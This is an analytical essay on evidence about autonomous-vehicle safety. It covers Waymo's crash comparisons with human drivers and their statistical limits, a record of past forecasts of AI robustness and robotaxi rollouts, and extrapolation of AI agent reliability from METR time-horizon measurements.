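Waymo's latest figures, which it announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

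| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's cars did best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They did worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind.

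### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with police records from the counties where its cars operate. They divide the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways.

Counting vehicles instead of crashes makes the human rate comparable with Waymo's, which includes every crash that one of its cars is in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

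The next step adjusts for where Waymo drives. The researchers divide each city into cells of about half a square mile and weight the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of driving there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average rate is 3. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark for Waymo is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. The method raised the human rates by 18% to 29% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024, according to Waymo's release notes.

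The last step corrects for unreported crashes. Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an injury, but the federal government estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. The correction divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for airbag or serious-injury crashes, for which it has no good estimate of under-reporting.

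Both adjustments are reasonable, and both favour Waymo. With them, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the figure would be 74%, and without either adjustment it would be roughly 66%.

### What three serious crashes can show

Three crashes are few enough that luck could have changed the number a lot. If a fleet's long-run average is *μ* crashes over some distance, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* crashes as e^(−*μ*)*μ*ᵏ/*k*!. A 95% interval leaves out averages so high that three crashes would be surprisingly few, and averages so low that three would be surprisingly many. The upper end is the average at which the chance of three crashes or fewer is 2.5%:

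e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 8.8

The lower end is 0.6, the average at which the chance of three or more serious crashes is 2.5%. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with any long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 serious crashes per 271.3 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is exact, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

The count of three may still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report and marks it as unknown until then. Waymo's figures for December 2025 already implied three serious crashes, so it has recorded none in the six months since, when human drivers would have had about 20. But even if late reports doubled the total to six, the reduction would be at least 77%.

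### Deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so none, some or all of those three crashes could have been fatal. For each possible number of fatal crashes, the table gives the 95% upper limit and the distance at which it would fall to the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles if no more fatal crashes happened.

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed |
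|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

None of the upper limits was below 1.09 in June 2026. With no fatal crashes, Waymo would have reached the required distance in July. At 4 million miles a week, it would get there around April 2027 with one fatal crash and around August 2028 with three. The national death rate is only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and counts people instead of vehicles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths in the places where it operates.

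Indirect evidence suggests that deaths are lower too. If serious crashes were as likely to be fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, its cars would have about 95% fewer fatal crashes. That likelihood could differ, because Waymo's cars don't speed, so a larger share of their worst crashes may involve somebody else speeding into them. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

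In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a reliability researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a car without taking precautions, so it is more realistic to calculate how much crash-free driving adds to people's existing confidence. But the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence. An engineer who trusts the simulations could already be convinced that the car would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, while a sceptic could reasonably wait until it has driven the miles.

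### An independent check

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies at the time had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which somebody complained of pain and left the scene.

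By this standard, about 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough to report, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 76% based on a Poisson interval for the 64 crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

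Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo says that California police records leave out many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but Waymo's rate was much further below the human rate in Los Angeles, which is also in California.

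The IIHS method probably favours human drivers, because many don't report crashes even when a reasonable person would. However, the institute had to rely on Waymo for the company's mileage and on companies for descriptions of their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of federal reports and found that the descriptions are often incomplete. At least 18% of those for crashes in which an airbag had deployed didn't mention it. If IIHS had missed a fifth of Waymo's reportable crashes for such reasons, the true reduction would still be about 61%.

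Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, which involved several companies' cars, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front.

### Does the result survive a stricter comparison?

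Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats, since a robotaxi has no driver and often no passenger. Among 167 driverless crashes, Jang found that somebody was injured in 44% of those with a passenger and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Its 82% reduction in airbag crashes is good evidence that having fewer people in its cars can't explain most of the benefit. By a rough calculation from Jang's figures, Waymo's injury crashes might have been 56% more common if every car had carried a passenger, which would lower the reduction from 82% to about 72%. Also dropping the adjustments for location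 and unreported crashes, though both are justified, would still leave a reduction of about 47%.

The average human driver may also be too easy to beat. Discussing the IIHS results, Streetsblog (2026) called the human standard far too low. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

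Researchers have also used insurance claims to compare self-driving cars with people driving newer cars, which have safety features such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so better equipment explains little of the difference.

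*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', though its cars had driven only about a million miles in the trial. Cruise's crash rate was much higher. Waymo's record is therefore no evidence about other companies' cars, and most of those companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

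Another limit is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. The human rate comes from the same areas and types of road, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, although the rate can't be adjusted for the time of day. But the results don't cover snow, or freeways, where California regulators recently stopped the cars.

### When the software changes

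Waymo updates its software often, so many versions of it drove the 271.3 million miles, and a new version could be worse than the average. Waymo says that recent versions account for most of the miles and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Its cars had driven nearly 100 million miles by mid-2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), so they drove nearly two-thirds of the total in the year after that.

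How quickly Waymo could detect a bad update depends on the kind of crash. In the 4 million miles they drive each week, its cars have between two and three injury crashes, so a doubling would be obvious within a couple of months. They have a serious-injury crash only about every 23 weeks, so detecting a doubling in those would take more than three years, by which time the software would have changed again. For the most serious crashes, Waymo has to rely on simulation and on the assumption that an update that made them more common would also increase minor ones.

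### Harms that crash counts leave out

The comparison with human drivers covers only crashes in which the Waymo made contact, because police data include only vehicles that did. If another car hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road, Waymo counts the crash, but if a driver swerves around it and hits somebody else, the crash is left out. The comparison also omits incidents without a collision, such as an ambulance waiting behind a stalled Waymo, the blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, and the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

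Nobody seems to have measured delays to ambulances and similar harms per mile for both human drivers and driverless cars, so a full comparison isn't possible. But in June 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimated that the company's fleet was preventing one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days. These other harms would have to seriously injure someone about that often to cancel the benefit.

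### When the evidence arrived

By 2020, Waymo had 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained staff at the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that this was enough to detect moderate or large differences only in minor events. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, December 2023) provided the first strong result on injuries. In 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had about three injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20. The upper confidence limit for three crashes is 8.8, well below 20, so luck was not a plausible explanation for the difference.

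| Type of crash | Clear evidence published | Driverless miles | Time since Phoenix opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police, or any injury | December 2023 | 7.1 million | 3 years |
| An airbag deployed | March 2025 or earlier | 44 million | at most 4½ years |
| Serious injury or death | May 2025 | 56.7 million | 4½ years |
| Death | not yet | over 271 million | over 6 years |

The airbag date is the latest possible one, because Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes against an expected 78, a difference so large that earlier data would probably have been enough. The serious-injury date comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes over the distance studied, and Waymo had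 at most three. All these results came from Waymo's own researchers or data releases. IIHS published its confirmation for police-reportable and injury crashes only in July 2026, more than two and a half years after Waymo's first result.

The cars were probably safer than people before anyone could show it. Waymo's injury rate was 0.41 per million miles in the 2023 paper and is 0.67 now. But the earlier figure is based on so few crashes that its interval runs from 0.09 to 1.2, and Waymo has since started counting more kinds of injury report. There is no sign that the cars became safer between 2023 and 2026, but they have now driven enough miles to show the difference from human drivers.

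## Past forecasts of robustness and how they fared

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks. Three measured ordinary ability: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in many subjects; and Something Something v2, a test of video recognition. The fourth, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured resistance to attack. Through the forecasting platform Hypermind, between 60 and 70 people gave a range of likely values for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The most accurate forecasters shared $5,000 per benchmark.

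| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only one of the four to fall short of its forecast. The record was still the 66.6% that a network had reached in March 2021, before the contest began. It passed the forecast of 70.4% in 2023, about a year late.

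The record score on MATH reached 50.3% almost three years earlier than forecasters expected. They had predicted 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which implied a score of 50.3% in the spring of 2025. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record was 69.6% by June 2023. By 2025 a leading model scored 97.3% on a 500-question version of the test, while the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 75.0%.

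The robustness forecast was reasonable. The result fell inside the forecasters' 90% range, unlike the results for MATH and MMLU, even though Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Robust accuracy had risen by about six points a year since 2017, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 74% in June 2022. The forecasters expected progress to slow but did not expect it to stop completely.

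Google published its 50.3% score on MATH on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Without that result, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well. Results from later years confirm that MATH progressed faster than they expected, but the contest had only one robustness benchmark.

### Does capability always beat the forecast?

Other forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on tests of ability. In a 2022 tournament examined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, gave the eventual MATH result a 9.3% chance and the MMLU result 7.2%. Experts in the field gave them 21.4% and 25%. The superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 a 2.3% chance.

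Later forecasts were closer, and some were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

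It therefore isn't a general rule that capability arrives earlier than forecast. Steinhardt's contest is still useful because the same people forecast progress in both capability and robustness on the same day. In 2021, they underestimated progress in language models and slightly overestimated progress in robust image recognition.

### Promises about driverless cars

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his eldest son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he would not need a licence. That was more of a goal than a forecast, and its deadline was autumn 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix a year later and in San Francisco in June 2024.

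Urmson was more careful in March 2016, when he said the technology might take three years or thirty to reach people and would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Phoenix fits that description, and Waymo's service there opened about a year and a half after the three-year mark.

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist and founder of several robot companies, has kept the fullest record of the industry's other promises. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) lists several by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. In July 2020 he predicted that Tesla would reach level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere in any conditions without a person, by the end of the year. That December he predicted full autonomy in 2021.

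Musk's forecasts for 2025 were smaller but also failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Musk wanted Tesla's robotaxi service to reach six more cities by the end of the year, but it reached none. In October he promised 500 cars in Austin, but in November he spoke of doubling a fleet that had started at 30.

Carmakers were just as optimistic. Brooks keeps a list of forecasts by industry leaders that a website collected by March 2017. In January 2026 the list had 20 forecasts (earlier versions had 21 and 23). The dates of 18 had passed, and Brooks judged that none of those had come true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) singles out as delusional the forecast that Audi would have a fully autonomous car by 2017. In 2014 the head of Daimler gave 2025 as a possible date for self-driving cars, but in November 2019 a successor announced a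 "reality check" (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). General Motors first promised self-driving cars in 1939, for 1960.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He expected delays, and most of his predictions about cars say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, and it succeeds if the event never happens. An executive's promise to deliver a product by a certain year fails if the product is late. Comparing how often each side was right would therefore favour Brooks.

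Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did. But nobody was trying to build one, so he doubted that he deserved any credit.

A fairer comparison applies the same rule to every forecast and measures the error in years. In the table, the forecast event is dated to the day a service with nobody in the driver's seat opens to the public, provided the service then lasts two years. A service still counts if remote staff help the cars.

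| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson (2015): no need for a licence | autumn 2019 | Phoenix in October 2020, San Francisco in June 2024 | 1 to 5 years too optimistic |
| Urmson (2016): easy places first | about 2019 | Phoenix in October 2020 | 1½ years too optimistic |
| Musk (2019): a million robotaxis | 2020 | not yet | nearly 6 years too optimistic so far |
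| Brooks (2018): a restricted taxi service in a major US city | not before 2021 | Phoenix area in October 2020 | 3 months too pessimistic |
| Brooks (2018): ten major US cities | not before 2025 | 2026 | none |
| Brooks (2018): a service in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | not before 2032 | San Francisco in June 2024 | 7½ years too pessimistic |
| Brooks (2018): 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | not yet | probably none |

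The carmakers do no better under this rule. General Motors came closest with Cruise, which fell four months short of the two years. Brooks correctly predicted how slowly the services would spread from city to city, but his largest error is at least as big as Musk's.

### How the wording decided the score

Brooks accepts neither of the misses in the table. In January 2020 he did not count Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, partly because Chandler is not a major city and remote staff watched every ride. A year later the service had opened to the public, but Brooks still excluded it because of the remote staff.

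Brooks had already stated this condition in a note dated January 2019, which says that a driverless car must have no driver inside "or even operating it remotely". Waymo says its remote staff only advise the car, so the service arguably qualified under the 2019 wording and failed only once Brooks excluded any person in the loop.

The date is also uncertain. Brooks's scorecards for 2020 and 2021 list it as 2022, but those from 2022 onwards list it as 2021. With the later date, the error would be 15 months instead of three.

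The San Francisco service is harder to dismiss as evidence against Brooks's forecast. He wrote in January 2025 that it "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for events that resemble a prediction but differ from what everyone expected, citing the remote staff and the cars' limited choice of stopping places. The second reason is fair, because the prediction specified "any pick-up and drop-off point" and the cars rarely leave Brooks at his own door.

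In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the definition for the 50-city forecast to include services with remote help. This was generous because it made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But if those services count in 50 cities, they should also count in one, and the San Francisco prediction then fails unless the services there didn't meet its condition on stopping places.

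Brooks also declared the 50-city forecast correct 18 months early, which was a little rash. He assumed that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. By November 2026 it had 13 to 15 areas, depending on the source, and growth at the same rate in 2027 would bring it to between 34 and 45. One area can also contain several of the 100 biggest cities. Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, ranks 84th by itself. Waymo may not keep growing this fast now that it has halted its driverless freeway rides, but it could prove Brooks wrong with less than a fivefold increase.

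Early verdicts have misled other people too. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That order stopped Cruise but not Waymo, which opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

### Speech recognition to 2030

In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021), the speech recognition researcher Awni Hannun made nine predictions about research and products. Hannun observed that programs had beaten professional transcribers on two standard tests, although people still understood speech better in most settings. Hannun wrote that speech recognition does not yet work "all the time, for everyone", but set no date for when it will. None of the nine predictions is a forecast of the accent gap.

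With four years to go, the predictions have a mixed record:

- Hannun expected developers to train most systems first on untranscribed speech. Google did so with its Universal Speech Model, but OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed audio.
- Researchers were to lose interest in lowering word error rates on common benchmarks by 2030, "possibly much sooner". Developers still compete on such leaderboards.
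- Instead of one transcript, speech recognition programs would pass on a graph of possible wordings and their likelihoods. Many new systems feed audio directly into a language model, which serves the same purpose by another route. However, NatWest's banking assistant still worked from a single transcript, and a list of alternatives might have prevented its confusion of "sixty" with "sixteen".
- Removing connections from a network, known as sparsity, would help speech recognition run on phones. It does save computing power, but it also widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers in Whisper's error rates.
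- Voice assistants would improve only incrementally, because language understanding would remain unsolved. This was the clearest miss. By 2024 people could hold open-ended spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

Hannun also predicted that 99% of transcription services would be automated by 2030, with people checking quality and handling the difficult recordings. Whether this comes true depends on what counts as a service. Automatic video captions could push the share above 99% by hours of audio even if people still did much of the paid work in courts and hospitals. The figure also measures the share of work automated rather than its accuracy.

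One of Hannun's supporting claims does bear on robustness. He said that programs had reached, or would soon reach, the lowest possible error rate on clips under ten seconds heard without context. The 2020 study of five commercial services suggests otherwise, because it found that errors on identical short phrases were nearly twice as common for Black speakers as for white speakers. At least one group was therefore probably still far from the limit. The claim was more plausible for the kinds of speech in the standard tests.

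### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

Stating where a system would work made forecasts more accurate, but didn't guarantee accuracy. Urmson's 2016 forecast and Brooks's prediction of a restricted taxi service both assumed easy conditions, and both were within two years of the Phoenix opening. Musk's forecast of level 5 autonomy allowed no restrictions, and as of January 2026 no company claimed to have achieved that level. Brooks's San Francisco forecast missed even though it concerned a single city and he would have counted a service limited to part of it.

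None of the car forecasts stated a failure rate, so people can still argue about whether some of them came true. The CIFAR-10 question had an exact score to predict, so its outcome was clear. A similar question for cars might be when a service would go a full year with less than one request for remote help per 2,000 miles. That would be about a tenth of the rate that Waymo's Californian cars recorded in the summer of 2026, which was one stop every 206 miles.

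In 2025 Brooks said the rate of human intervention would decide whether driverless taxis succeed, but gave no target. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. The Californian figure is far better, although it covers only requests for which a car stopped.

Past experience was a good guide for self-driving cars, since anyone who checked how General Motors' promises had turned out since 1939 would have doubted the ones in the 2017 list. It was less helpful for CIFAR-10, where continuing the trend gave a worse forecast than the forecasting contest did. Forecasts made by fitting curves to the performance of today's AI agents could go wrong in the same way.

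Forecasters with something to sell made the most one-sided errors. All 18 industry forecasts that have come due gave dates that were too early. Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy, and their errors went in both directions. Brooks points out that Musk's predictions raised Tesla's share price, so they may have paid off even though they were wrong. Brooks isn't neutral either, since he runs a robot company, has a reputation as a sceptic and marks his own predictions.

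Practice and formal scoring probably help too. AI experts who submitted numerical forecasts in the 2022 tournament did better than its superforecasters, although Steinhardt had thought, from casual conversations, that AI experts were worse than professional forecasters. Steinhardt began making formal forecasts in 2022, and the results a year later fell near the middle of the predicted range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two results are too few to prove skill, and none of these forecasts concerned robustness.

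### How many independent forecasts are there?

A few famous misses prove little, because people remember bold forecasts that failed and forget cautious ones. The essay *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the forecasts it checked for that year were too optimistic about AI, but warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish notable predictions. The list of industry forecasts partly avoids this problem because the website had collected them by 2017, before most of their dates arrived, so nobody could pick out the failures afterwards. But it still includes only forecasts from people willing to name a date.

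The 18 forecasts are also far from independent. Carmakers read the same news, hired from the same laboratories and feared falling behind the same rivals. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The 18 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Musk's repeated promises add little, because they come from one person with the same reasons for optimism each time. The 60 or more people in Steinhardt's contest all forecast the same series of CIFAR-10 scores, so they provide only one test of whether robustness comes late, no matter how well averaging cancelled out their individual mistakes.

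That leaves roughly three independent cases: the CIFAR-10 question, the industry's promises and Brooks's predictions. Urmson's forecast counts among the industry's promises, and Hannun made no dated forecast of robustness. The forecasts in the first two cases were too optimistic. Brooks was too pessimistic about the first services but has so far been right about how slowly they would spread. Three cases are too few to justify a rule such as adding five years to every forecast.

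More contests like Steinhardt's could settle the question. Each would need to have the same people forecast results on both an ordinary test and a harder version of the same task. If robustness fell further short of its forecast than ordinary performance did in at least nine of ten independent pairs, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because with even odds for each pair that would happen only about 1% of the time.

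## Extrapolating the reliability of today's AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large piece of software. METR, a research nonprofit, measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the time horizon at a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

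An agent that fails half the time is not reliable enough to do a day's work unchecked. Forecasters have three ways to estimate how long higher success rates will take. They can add up the work needed for each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%), assume that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of a task, or measure reliability directly and extrapolate the trend.

### The march of nines

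Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving until 2022, described the "march of nines" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

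Karpathy's rule is about work, so the time it implies depends on how fast effort grows. Suppose each nine would take *W* years at today's level of effort, and effort doubles every *d* years. The time to gain *k* nines is then:

time = d × log₂(1 + k × W × ln 2 / d)

The table shows the result if each nine takes two years' work at today's level.

| Nines gained | Constant effort | Effort doubles every two years | Effort doubles every year |
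|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years |

Two people who both accept the rule can therefore disagree by more than five years about the fourth nine.

Each extra nine may also take more work than the last. If each takes ten times as much, doubling effort every year only keeps the pace steady, at one nine every 3.3 years. The philosopher Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every six months, that increase would take about 20 doublings, or ten years. But Ord's figure describes how well language models predict text, and agents' failures on METR's tasks have fallen far faster.

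The CIFAR-10 record for resisting attacks fits Karpathy's rule badly if training images count as work. The 2024 record used six times as many synthetic images as the 2023 record but improved on it by only about a twentieth of a nine. Karpathy meant engineering work, though, which is harder to count. No developer publishes how much of it each nine took, so the rule is hard to test and can't be used by itself to predict a date.

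### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a rule that does give dates. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon, *T*. On a task of length *t*:

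chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, as it would if long tasks were made up of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task.

The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *T* × log₂(1/*p*), so the 80% horizon is 0.32*T* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*T*. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, these are 39 minutes and less than two minutes.

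If all horizons double at the same pace, these ratios imply time lags between reliability levels. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of about 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, an agent should reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 22 months after one reached 50%. For 80% reliability, the lag is about six months. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds 12 months.

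Ord used the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, and his rounded lags were one year for 80% reliability and four years for 99%. The ratio between the horizons is constant in this model, so the lags are now about half as long only because horizons are growing faster.

### What METR finds at 80%

METR gives agents more than 200 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with answers a computer can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually times skilled professionals on the same tasks and runs each agent six times per task. It then fits a curve of success against human time and reads the 50% and 80% horizons from it.

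Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for six models from late 2025 and early 2026. The third column below shows the result of applying Ord's formula to the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
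| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

The formula is too optimistic for all six models. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's figures are four to ten times shorter, and typically about six. Four of the six predictions still fall within METR's wide 95% intervals, and the six misses are not independent, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

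At 3.6 months per doubling, a sixfold difference is a lag of about nine months instead of six months. Comparing release dates gives a similar estimate without a formula. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the 50% horizons of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Ord gives that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length | First reached at 50% | Reached at 80% | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 10 months |
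| 1 hour 32 minutes | o3, April 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 months |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | GPT-5, August 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months |

METR has since changed its set of tasks, and other models may have reached the marks slightly earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came within two minutes of the second row's mark in February. Even so, the lag from 50% to 80% reliability on METR's tasks was about ten months, when time horizons were doubling about every four months.

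### Why the constant rate fails on short tasks

In February 2026, Ord dropped his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis in which agents fail less often per minute as a task continues. Agents do better than the constant-rate formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks that matter for high reliability.

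However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and nine hours on the other half. Overall, it fails 29% of the time in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive nine hours, only 8% fail in the tenth, because nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant on every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that measuring METR's curve more precisely cannot show which explanation is right. The curve could look the same even if the failure rate rose during each task.

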